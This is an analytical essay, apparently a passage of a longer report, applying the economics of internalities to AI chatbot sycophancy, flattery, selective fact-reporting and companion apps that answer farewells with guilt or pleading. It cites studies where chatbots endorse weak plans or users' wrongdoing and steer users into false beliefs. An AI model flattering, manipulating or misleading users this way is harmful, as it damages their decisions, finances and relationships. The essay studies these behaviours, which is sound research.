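# AI behaviour that users like, choose and are harmed by

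## What it means for a liked behaviour to harm the person who likes it

Many people enjoy and seek out certain behaviours in AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some of these behaviours leave them worse off. The main ones are agreeing with whatever the user thinks, flattering the user, and acting as a companion in ways that keep the conversation going. Long before chatbots, economists encountered the same general problem in overwork and car purchases. They use the term "internality" for the harm people do to themselves by making a choice that is not in their own interest.

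In April 2025 a Reddit user told ChatGPT about a joke business selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. OpenAI had released an update on 25 April that "aimed to please the user", according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and began withdrawing it three days later. Suppose a second user has a serious but weak plan for a shop, $30,000 in savings, and similar praise from ChatGPT. She enjoys the praise, clicks the thumbs-up and signs a lease. She likes the reply and would ask again, but she loses her own money by acting on it.

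### The behaviours and their names

A single reply proves little about an AI model, so what matters is its dispositions, the stable tendencies in how it behaves across many conversations. Researchers measure a disposition as a rate or an average score. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) found excessive praise in 12.0 per cent of replies from the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the rate was 41.9 per cent on moral reasoning and 0.3 per cent on chemistry. People who use the model to talk over a quarrel will therefore experience this disposition quite differently from people who use it for homework.

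Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users beyond what the facts warrant. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophantic. Warranted praise is harder to define. Vennemeyer and colleagues score how much praise a reply contains, estimate how much the user's contribution deserves given the ability expected of that user, and count only the excess as flattery. Warm congratulations for getting an easy sum right would be warranted for a five-year-old but flattery for an engineer. The line between warranted praise and flattery is still blurry. Two veteran schoolteachers who labelled replies independently matched the researchers' labels only moderately (0.454 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The method also measures flattery separately from agreement, which is useful because a reply can correct users and overpraise them at the same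 time.

Social sycophancy means affirming the user's actions and self-image, as distinct from agreeing with a factual claim. The term comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' research group. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by the same group, gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply validates the user while disagreeing with their literal statement, so a test that looks only for agreement would miss it. There is also no outside fact that settles whether the validation was deserved, as there would be for a claim about the capital of France.

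An AI shows relationship-seeking behaviour when it presents itself as a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, give the examples of humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and the gradual sharing of supposed secrets. They had another AI model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for this behaviour on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose by about 0.95 points a year.

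The same study uses an old distinction in psychology between liking, the pleasure an activity gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but wanting can persist as liking fades, so that a person keeps returning to something they enjoy less and less. Gambling is a familiar, severe example. A companion app would still have excellent usage figures if its users kept wanting to use it after their liking for it had faded.

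### Why it matters what users like

What customers like affects which products sell, and with chatbots it also shapes the product directly, because companies train the models on people's ratings. A company starts with a model that has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing. This model is fluent but a poor assistant, so the company shows people two replies to the same question and asks which is better, or collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users. Engineers typically use a large number of these judgments to build a second program, called a reward model, that predicts how highly a person would rate any new reply. They then adjust the chat model over many rounds so that its replies earn higher predicted ratings. Ratings are only one part of training, but whatever raters reward becomes more frequent. Raters seldom find out how the advice worked out, and the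 woman with the shop, for example, clicked thumbs-up before she signed the lease.

When raters prefer agreement, a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, note from earlier work that such preference data can favour replies that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. In their own experiments, participants rated an assistant instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the same model without those instructions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who had a choice picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones, because the conversation was easy and they felt understood rather than because of the quality of the advice. OpenAI's own diagnosis of its April 2025 update, quoted by the software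 developer Simon Willison (2025), was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Where the idea of an internality comes from

The word "internality" goes back to *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993), where it means a "within-person externality", a consequence of people's own behaviour that affects them but that they ignore or weigh too lightly. The paper is about melioration, the habit of choosing whatever gives the most reward now without considering how the choice affects later rewards.

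The first illustration is a diner who can have hamburger or caviar for free. He enjoys hamburger the same amount however often he eats it, but enjoys caviar less with repetition. If he considers only which he would enjoy more tonight, he will eat caviar until he likes it no more than hamburger, and lose a pleasure he could have kept by eating it less often. The workaholic is a worse case, because the harm strengthens the habit. Long hours spoil his life at home, which makes work more appealing by comparison, so he works even longer.

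A companion chatbot could work the same way if it made human company seem worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found limited evidence of this. People who had just talked with an affirming AI expected to need more effort to feel understood by those closest to them, but this expectation doesn't show that their relationships suffered.

People make this sort of mistake even with money at stake. In a 1986 experiment that Herrnstein and colleagues recount, 17 volunteers earned two cents each time they pressed either of two keys, with a wait after each press. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the volunteer had chosen key 1 in the last ten presses. Pressing key 2 every time therefore earned the most, and pressing only key 1 earned about two-thirds as much. Nobody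 found the best plan, and all but one of the volunteers chose key 1 more often than key 2. Over 40 per cent chose key 1 at least nine times in ten.

In the 1993 experiments, volunteers did worse when the effects of a choice were spread over more of their later choices, and explicit instructions on how to earn the most helped only partly. The experiments used small sums in a laboratory, and the researchers concede that melioration fails as a general theory of human choice. Many people, for example, avoid drugs because they fear addiction.

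Herrnstein and colleagues separate cognitive from motivational causes of choices that harm the person making them. In the cognitive cases, people may not know about the later consequence, or may know but not see what to do about it. In the motivational cases, they see it perfectly well but give in because the reward is immediate and the harm comes later. The cause affects what help a person would accept. Someone who knows that a chatbot takes up the evening, and opens it anyway, may welcome a commitment device (a tool for restricting one's own later behaviour, such as a self-imposed time limit), but someone who has never noticed has no reason to want one.

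Allcott and Sunstein (2015), in *Regulating Internalities*, defined internalities more broadly, as "externalities that individuals impose on themselves" through any action against their own best interest. This definition no longer requires repetition, so a single bad purchase counts, as would signing one lease because of a flattering reply.

### A model with one user

Allcott and Sunstein also supply a model, and it is short. In textbook economics a person buys a product if its value to that person exceeds its price. They split that value in two. Decision value, *d*, is what the product seems worth at the moment of choosing (economists say decision utility). True value, *v*, is what it turns out to be worth to that same person (experienced utility). The gap between them is the bias, *b*, in money:

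*d* = *v* + *b*, and the person buys if *d* > *p*, where *p* is the price.

A positive *b* means that the person overrates the product. Allcott and Sunstein write *d* = *v* − *b* because their main example is a good that people underuse. Car buyers often overlook what they would save on fuel (40 per cent of Americans said they had not thought about fuel costs in their latest purchase), so they undervalue economical cars. With flattery and companionship, the worry is that people overrate the product, so *b* is added here instead of subtracted.

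Suppose a companion app costs $10 a month, and one user thinks it is worth $14 a month to them when it is really worth $5. The bias is $14 − $5 = $9. The user subscribes because $14 is more than the price, and loses $5 every month by paying $10 for $5 of value. The loss is smaller than the bias because the user pays $10 rather than the $14 they thought the app was worth.

A second user has the same $9 bias, but the app's true value to them is $12. They think it is worth $21, subscribe, and come out $2 ahead. They would have subscribed without the bias too, so it does them no harm. Bias costs people money when it leads them to buy something they would otherwise have turned down. Evidence that users overrate a chatbot is therefore not enough to show that using it harms them.

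Many chatbots are free. When *p* is zero, a user loses only if *v* is negative, meaning that the chatbot leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, counting the hours spent. This is a high bar for showing harm from a product that also helps with tasks such as tax forms, so it is often fairer to compare a flattering assistant with a candid one at the same price. Then *v* is the extra true value of the flattery, which may well be negative, and the user picks the flattering assistant whenever *v* + *b* is positive. For example, if *b* is $9, a user will choose a flattering assistant that is worth $8 less to them than the candid one.

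The older account of melioration fits the same arithmetic. Herrnstein and colleagues use an index, μ, for the weight a person puts on later consequences, from 0 for someone who ignores them to 1 for someone who counts them in full. Say the first user's app gives $14 of pleasure now and does $9 of damage later, perhaps to neglected friendships. Its true value is $5 whatever the user believes. Its decision value is 14 − 9μ, so the bias is 9 × (1 − μ). At μ = 0, the bias is the $9 above. At μ = one-third, the app seems worth $11, so a user who is well aware of the damage still subscribes. The app seems worth less than its $10 price only when μ is above four-ninths.

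In this model, a rating clicked straight after a reply records something close to *d*. Training on such ratings pushes *d* up, but *d* can rise because the answer is better, which raises *v*, or because it is more flattering, which may raise only *b*. The rating does not distinguish between the two. Kirk and colleagues conclude from their month-long trial that short-term preferences of the kind developers use in training overstate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking behaviour. Observing what people choose is not enough to find *v*, and the rules economists use to find it are open to dispute.

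### Hidden quality and harm to others

Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, argued for adding "behavioral market failures", which stem from human error, to economists' list of market failures. Internalities belong in this category. Two older kinds of market failure are easy to confuse with internalities.

Hidden quality is a feature of a product that buyers cannot judge before use, and sometimes not even after it. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them, and Nelson's later *Advertising as Information* restates the division. The style of a dress is a search quality, because a shopper can see it in the shop. The taste of canned tuna is an experience quality, because the buyer has to open the can to find out. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers cannot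 judge even after using them. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of brake shoes. New ones work equally well whether or not the old ones were worn out, so the driver never learns whether the garage replaced them needlessly.

When a product's quality is hidden, the buyer is missing a fact about it, whereas users can see flattery for themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who discuss ChatGPT online recognise its sycophancy and welcome it, and that a few defend it as something like a therapist's technique. The effect of the flattery on them over time is harder to see, so some cases are mixed.

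The other is an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the purchase or use. Car exhaust is the standard example, because the driver and the dealer are both content while someone else breathes the fumes. A buyer's contentment is therefore no evidence against an externality, but it is the first evidence people will cite against an internality.

A car can harm other people through its carbon emissions and its driver through a fuel bill the driver overlooked when buying it. In 2012 the US road-safety regulator estimated that stricter fuel-economy standards would bring net private gains of $475 billion, against $61 billion from reduced harm to others. Such large gains to buyers make sense only if something, such as their own mistakes, had kept them from already choosing economical cars. But in studies of how used-car prices respond to the price of petrol, one found that buyers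 count 76 per cent of future fuel costs, and two others found that they count nearly all. Allcott and Sunstein leave open whether the regulator's engineering model overstated the gains, the price studies mismeasured the internality, or some other market failure is at work.

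## Telling this failure apart from hidden defects and harm to others

A fuel-economy sticker helps a car buyer who doesn't know how much petrol the car will burn. It helps less if the buyer knows the figure and ignores it, and it does nothing for a passer-by breathing the fumes. Chatbots need the same sorting before anyone picks a remedy. Three questions do most of the work, asked in this order and about one behaviour at a time:

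1. Who bears the harm?
2. Can the user see the behaviour, and also see that it is unwarranted in this answer?
3. If someone tells the user plainly, does the user choose differently?

The first question is who bears the harm, because the answer separates externalities from everything else. The other two questions apply to harm to the user.

Users can notice a behaviour more easily than they can tell that it is unwarranted. The woman with the weak plan for a shop could see that ChatGPT had praised it. She would have had to judge the plan herself to know that the praise was undeserved, and if she could do that, she had little reason to ask ChatGPT.

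Telling her plainly means explaining that the assistant praises weak and strong plans alike, so the praise in this answer is no evidence of how good her plan is. A general remark that chatbots can flatter is a much weaker warning. She can then reconsider whether to keep using the assistant and whether to act on what it said.

| Who is harmed? | Does the user see that it is unwarranted? | Does the user choose differently once told? | Failure |
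|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Either | Either | Externality |
| The user | No | Yes | Hidden quality |
| The user | Yes | No | Internality, or a taste |
| The user | No | No | Hidden quality plus an internality or a taste |
| The user | Yes | Yes | Internality from an overlooked cost |

The last row describes someone who recognises the flattery but has never considered how it harms them. Herrnstein and colleagues would call the cause cognitive, and information can correct it. The table includes "a taste" because some people may know about the harm and still find the flattery worth it. Further evidence is needed to tell them apart from people who are making a mistake.

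### How visible sycophancy is

The case for treating sycophancy as an internality depends on users being able to see it, and some clearly can. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT and sorted them by theme.

Some users recognised sycophancy from stock praise, such as being told they had asked an "absolutely phenomenal question". Others tested the chatbot on something they already knew. One startup founder proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. People also compared its answers with those of other chatbots, search engines and books, or noticed that it reversed its answer when they reworded a question. Only the stock praise is visible in a single reply. The other methods take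 knowledge or effort, and a user who trusts the answer has no reason to check it.

Some users blamed the behaviour on training on human ratings, and many suspected a business decision to keep people engaged. Others blamed users themselves, saying that chatbots return the tone and opinions people bring. In response, some wrote instructions demanding criticism, some learned to skip the compliments, and some switched to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. By a rough count based on word lists, positive feelings about sycophancy appeared in 10.0 per cent of the discussion and negative ones in 9.5 per cent.

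The study cannot show how many users notice sycophancy, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words like "flattery" and "sycophantic", which people who had noticed nothing had little reason to use. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites the study for the claim that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, but Noshin and colleagues did not measure that.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs with the help of two chatbots. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. When interviewed about how the chatbots differed, 12 students had noticed no difference, five mentioned things like formatting or tone, and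 only seven described anything resembling agreeableness. Some thought their own questions had caused the difference.

Half of these students also described everyday chatbots contradicting themselves to agree. They knew about sycophancy in general, but most still missed it in the answers they were given. The experiment made it hard to spot, since Bo and colleagues varied the chatbots' agreement with mistakes but kept their tone similar.

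Outsiders recognise sycophancy by its tone. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people who read other users' conversations rated chatbots instructed to be sycophantic as more sycophantic than chatbots instructed to challenge the user. Their ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, but had mixed views of uncritical agreement. A company that removed the obsequiousness and kept the agreement could therefore make its chatbot more popular and its sycophancy harder to notice.

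People asking about their own quarrels may also mistake slanted advice for impartial advice. Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written reflections for words like "objective" and "unbiased", and found such descriptions in 7 per cent of reflections on the sycophantic AI and 8 per cent of those on the non-sycophantic one, which is not a significant difference. This is weak evidence because it counts only people who raised the subject themselves, but it fits the students' experience that a user can notice a warm tone and miss the slant.

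### A company that wants to look reliable

Sycophancy can arise even when nobody likes it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026; a different Cheng) models a case in which agreement earns no reward. The company advertises how reliable its AI is on some tasks. The user doesn't know whether it is as reliable on her own tasks, but the company wants her to think so.

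Suppose the woman expects her shop to make $40,000 a year, but the AI's evidence alone points to $0. A sensible forecaster combines the evidence with the prior belief, giving more weight to more reliable evidence. Cheng and Reshidi call this weight β. With the values from their illustration, an AI as reliable as advertised has a β of 0.97, so it forecasts 0.03 × $40,000 = $1,200. If the AI is much less reliable on small shops, with a β of 0.3, its honest forecast is 0.7 × $40,000 = $28,000. More reliable sources therefore give answers further from what the user already believed.

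A weak AI that is meant to look reliable should then exaggerate, which is the opposite of sycophancy. If nobody checks, the company's best policy is to multiply the gap between the AI's answer and the user's belief by √(0.97 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.8. The AI would move $21,600 away from her figure instead of $12,000, and forecast about $18,400. If users check a quarter of all answers at random, the best multiplier falls to about 1.19 and the forecast is about $25,700. Some exaggeration would remain even if users checked every answer.

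The result can reverse when users check surprising answers more often, as people tend to do. A check counts against a weak AI even when it has answered honestly, because its answers are further from the truth than those of the AI in the advertisement. The company therefore benefits from answers that nobody checks, which are the ones close to what the user already thinks. In Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, users almost never check unsurprising answers and check about a quarter of surprising ones. The AI then shifts about 85 per cent of its assessments towards the user's belief and exaggerates only the most surprising ones. In most cases like the shop's, the forecast would be above the honest $28,000.

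This sycophancy comes from hidden quality. The user doesn't prefer agreement, and her only disadvantage is not knowing how reliable the AI is on her topic. Removing rewards for agreement from training would leave the company's incentive in place, and checking all answers equally would replace flattery with exaggeration. But the incentive to flatter disappears as the AI's real reliability on the topic approaches the advertised level. She therefore needs to know how often the AI is right about small shops, which a warning like "This chatbot may agree with you" doesn't include.

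The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the user knows the company's policy for slanting answers, which few real users do. Its main strength is that it predicts more sycophancy on some topics than others. Cheng and Reshidi cite earlier findings that AI models agree with a self-declared expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. But training on human ratings could produce the same pattern if raters find legal errors harder to catch.

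### What information can and cannot do

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked how much knowing about sycophancy protects a user who reasons perfectly. They use the term "delusional spiralling" for what happened to people like Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of talking with a chatbot, Torres believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family. He kept spiralling even after he came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy.

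Their simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50 per cent for each. In the simulation vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. If she currently gives "dangerous" a 60 per cent chance, she voices that opinion 60 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately gathers two facts, such as news headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
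3. The chatbot tells her one thing. With probability π it is sycophantic, and makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Then the next round begins.

At first she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each claim of danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. One such claim takes her from 50 to 60 per cent, and a second to 69. She is now more likely to voice the fear again, and the chatbot is more likely to support it with another claim of danger. Once she has heard 12 more claims of danger than of safety, she is over 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic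 spiral.

They ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common at a π of just 0.1, and happened half the time when the chatbot was always sycophantic. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often at every level, so both the false claims and the agreement contributed to the harm.

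Banning falsehoods only partly helps, because a chatbot can still mislead users by choosing which facts to report. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot has two facts, each with a 40 per cent chance of pointing to danger. If it reports one at random, she gets evidence of danger 40 per cent of the time. If it picks the more agreeable fact, she gets it 1 − (3/5)² = 64 per cent of the time, so most of what she hears supports her mistaken belief even though all of it is true. In the simulations, truthful but selective chatbots caused fewer spirals than lying ones, but still significantly more than impartial ones.

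Selected evidence can mislead real people too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to work out a rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 per cent discovered it, nearly five times the rate among people helped by an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

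Chandra and colleagues then gave their user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but she had to estimate how often hers was sycophantic (π). Spirals became much rarer. With a chatbot that could lie, however, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the chatbot agreed with her so regularly that she soon noticed and stopped trusting it. A chatbot that was truthful but selective was harder to detect, and it misled the informed user more than a lying one did.

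Knowing that the chatbot selects its facts does not fully protect her, because she cannot tell whether it selected this one. Suppose she also knew that π was exactly 0.5 and that the chatbot never lied. After she voices her fear, the chatbot will give her a fact pointing to danger 72 per cent of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 52 per cent of the time if they are safe. The fact is still evidence, so she should multiply her odds of danger by 72 ÷ 52, or about 1.4, instead of 1.5. She should also give extra weight to any fact that contradicts her. These corrections are right on average, but an unlucky run of facts that agree with her can still lead her to a false conclusion. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, similarly conclude that real users adjust for sycophancy on average.

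Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist. This is a slight overstatement, because the simulated user hears only from the chatbot, while a real user can also call a doctor. There is some evidence for the feedback loop in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs containing delusions and found that a statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user.

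*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of telling people about the problem. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic AI about a real quarrel of their own. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, the sort of notice that recent disclosure bills favour. A third group saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

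The bare notice had no detectable effect. The warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the AI and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The results are consistent with an effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations on people's sense of being right, so the warnings may have helped a little. People felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this may be how the advice continues to influence them.

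### Four cases

When a companion app pleads with a user who is leaving, the user bears the harm, mostly in lost time. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp said goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps. Five of the apps answered 37.4 per cent of these farewells with guilt, pleading or other emotional pressure. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

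In the next experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They stayed for an average of 16 seconds when the companion replied with a polite farewell, and 98 seconds when it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity and anger each accounted for some of the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

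Users can see the pleading, and a separate group rated all the manipulative farewells as more manipulative than a neutral one. When people see the pressure and want to go but stay anyway, without enjoying it more, that suggests an internality in which wanting and liking diverge. But De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether people leave sooner once someone explains the tactic. The promise of "one more thing" also has a hidden part, because users can't know whether it is worth hearing until they have stayed. That message made people no more inclined to quit the app than a neutral farewell did, whereas "I exist solely for you" made them more inclined to quit.

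Suppose a chatbot praises a weak business plan and the owner loses her savings. Suppliers or relatives who lent her money may lose theirs too. She sees the praise but usually can't tell that it is undeserved. Such praise can go far beyond politeness. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied conversations that had gone badly wrong and found that 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. One described the user's idea as the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The rate should be lower in ordinary conversations.

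Two of the Reddit users chose differently once they learned that a chatbot's approval was unreliable, which suggests that their problem was hidden quality. The startup founder who caught ChatGPT approving bad ideas set it to challenge him and tried a rival chatbot. Another user had felt sure that a project would succeed, but gave it up after learning that the encouragement was flattery. That user may have overreacted, since worthless praise is not evidence that a project is bad. An owner who knows that the approval is unreliable but signs the lease anyway, because the praise feels so good, has an internality instead.

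Advice that a quarrel was the other person's fault probably involves all three failures. The other person, who never opened the app, may wait a long time for an apology, which is an externality however much the user likes the advice. The user may also lose a friend, since Cheng and colleagues found that affirming advice made people less willing to repair a quarrel. The slant seems hard to see from inside the conversation, so the defect is probably hidden from the user. The label experiment suggests that a general warning changes little, so the advice probably still appeals to users who have been warned.

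When an employer buys an assistant for its staff, the employer bears the loss if the assistant's flattery makes their work worse. This loss isn't an externality, because the employer took part in the purchase. But the employer doesn't read the chats, so it has little chance of seeing the flattery. It may rely on staff ratings, which can mislead. When Naveed and Fain had people revise emails with AI feedback, the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between a candid assistant and sycophantic ones. Yet across their studies, people trusted the candid assistant less than the same AI without special instructions. In the debugging experiment, the agreeable chatbot did worse but got similar ratings for helpfulness.

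An employer gets no pleasure from an assistant flattering its staff, so it would probably switch assistants if someone showed it the effect on their work. Its problem is therefore one of hidden quality. The staff can have an internality if they enjoy the agreement and learn less because of it. They may also have reason to check only surprising answers. Cheng and Reshidi note that this is rational for people who are blamed only when they depart from usual practice, which is the case in many jobs. An assistant tuned to look reliable to such staff would tell them to keep doing what they already do.

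### Splitting one behaviour into parts

A single behaviour can involve several failures, so it is more useful to measure how much of the harm each one causes than to decide which one the behaviour "really" is. This takes three groups of similar users: one with a candid assistant, one with a flattering assistant, and one with the same flattering assistant plus a plain statement about its answer.

Suppose 300 people with plans as weak as the shop owner's are split into three groups of 100. Ten people sign a lease after candid advice, 40 after flattery, and 25 after flattery with a statement that the assistant praises weak and strong plans alike. Flattery then causes 30 extra leases per 100 people. The statement prevents 15 of these, so those 15 are due to hidden quality. The other 15 are signed even with the statement, so they are due to internality, except for any owners who would knowingly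 accept the risk for the sake of the encouragement. If all 30 extra shops fail and each costs its suppliers $2,000, the externality is $60,000, half from each set of 15 shops.

The split is unreliable if owners ignore the statement because it is vague, or don't believe it. The leases they sign will then look like internalities even though the owners are still missing a fact. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners warned about the chatbot in general and never pointed to a slanted sentence in the conversation, so we can't tell from their result how much of the influence would remain after a warning about the particular answer.

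## Testing agreement and flattery in single conversations

To show that people like a behaviour that harms them, an experiment has to measure liking and harm separately. It also needs a comparison group, and the choice of group can reverse the result.

Ratings are the easiest way to measure how much people like a chatbot, but they have no consequences for the people giving them, who may rate a chatbot highly out of politeness. A choice between two chatbots is better evidence, especially if people know their pick may decide which one they get for a later task that pays money.

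The measure of harm must not depend on the user's approval, so a problem with a right answer works well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people who used an ordinary chatbot seldom found the rule about numbers, yet they grew more confident between the first round and the third. A satisfaction survey would not have revealed this harm. When a problem has no right answer, researchers can measure harm by the money people earn, the opinion of a judge who doesn't know which chatbot they used, or the view of the other person in a quarrel.

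The measured effect of flattery depends on the comparison group. In the earlier example of 100 owners with weak plans for shops, ten signed a lease after candid advice and 40 after flattery. If 50 would have signed with no advice, the flattering chatbot causes 30 more leases than a candid one but 10 fewer than no chatbot. A company deciding how to train its chatbot needs the comparison with candid advice, while an owner deciding whether to consult a flattering chatbot needs the comparison with no advice. Flattery would look even worse compared with a chatbot that condemned every plan, good or bad, because perhaps only two owners would then sign, but no company sells such a chatbot.

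### How often chatbots take the user's side

In 2025 Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used three sets of material:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply from Reddit or a newspaper columnist.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers say who was in the wrong. The verdict had gone against the author of every post.
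- 6,560 statements about dubious or harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

One Reddit user found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. People judged that visitors should take their rubbish home, but OpenAI's model GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

In the published article, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The gap is in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took it to mean 49 per cent more likely. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives the underlying rates for the advice requests. Among replies that took a side, humans endorsed the action in 39 per cent and the models in 77 to 94 per cent, or 87 per cent on average. The models' average was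 therefore 48 points higher, which is more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also reads the published chart in points. The 49 matches the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47), although the 47 is the models' rate on the harmful actions, with no human rate to compare it with.

Counting every reply narrows the gap between models and humans to 13 points. Cheng and colleagues left out replies that took no explicit side, which made up 57 to 86 per cent of each model's replies to the advice requests and 68 per cent of the human ones. With those replies included, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25 per cent of the time and humans about 12 per cent, so the models were still twice as likely to endorse it.

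On the Reddit quarrels, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts where Reddit had ruled against the poster, so any honest disagreement with Reddit counts as sycophancy. A fairer test describes each quarrel to the model twice, once from each side. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 quarrels and GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, the model told both sides that they were not at fault in 25 per cent of quarrels. The rate was 19 per cent when the model was told to put accuracy first, and 63 per cent when it was told to agree. In some quarrels nobody is at fault, so the ideal rate may not be zero, but an instruction to agree should not change who is at fault.

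### Effects on people's own quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels posted on Reddit, where humans had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. In one quarrel, a 15-year-old girl tells her mother in front of relatives that her aunt really raised her. Participants then read a reply that said they were either right or wrong. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot over eight turns.

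The table shows how much people's answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic advice.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, supposedly human or AI adviser | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

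The effects were smallest for real quarrels, where people knew more than the chatbot and had probably already made up their minds. Willingness to repair covers people's intentions to apologise, improve the situation, and change their own behaviour. The researchers didn't check whether anyone apologised in real life.

People in the imagined quarrels wrote a message to the other person. Of those given non-sycophantic advice, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those given sycophantic advice. But the instructions asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so some may have repeated the verdict they had just read.

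People rated the quality of the sycophantic advice 9 to 15 per cent higher, and their stated likelihood of returning for similar questions was 13 per cent higher. They also trusted the adviser's competence 6 to 8 per cent more and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent more. These are ratings and stated intentions. Each participant saw only one adviser, so nobody had to choose between them.

Giving the same verdict in a close friend's voice rather than in neutral prose made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the adviser more and rated the advice higher when they believed a human had written it, but the sycophancy influenced them just as much when they believed an AI had. The sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. However, the researchers didn't assign those perceptions at random, so people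 who already agreed with the advice may have been more likely to see the adviser as objective.

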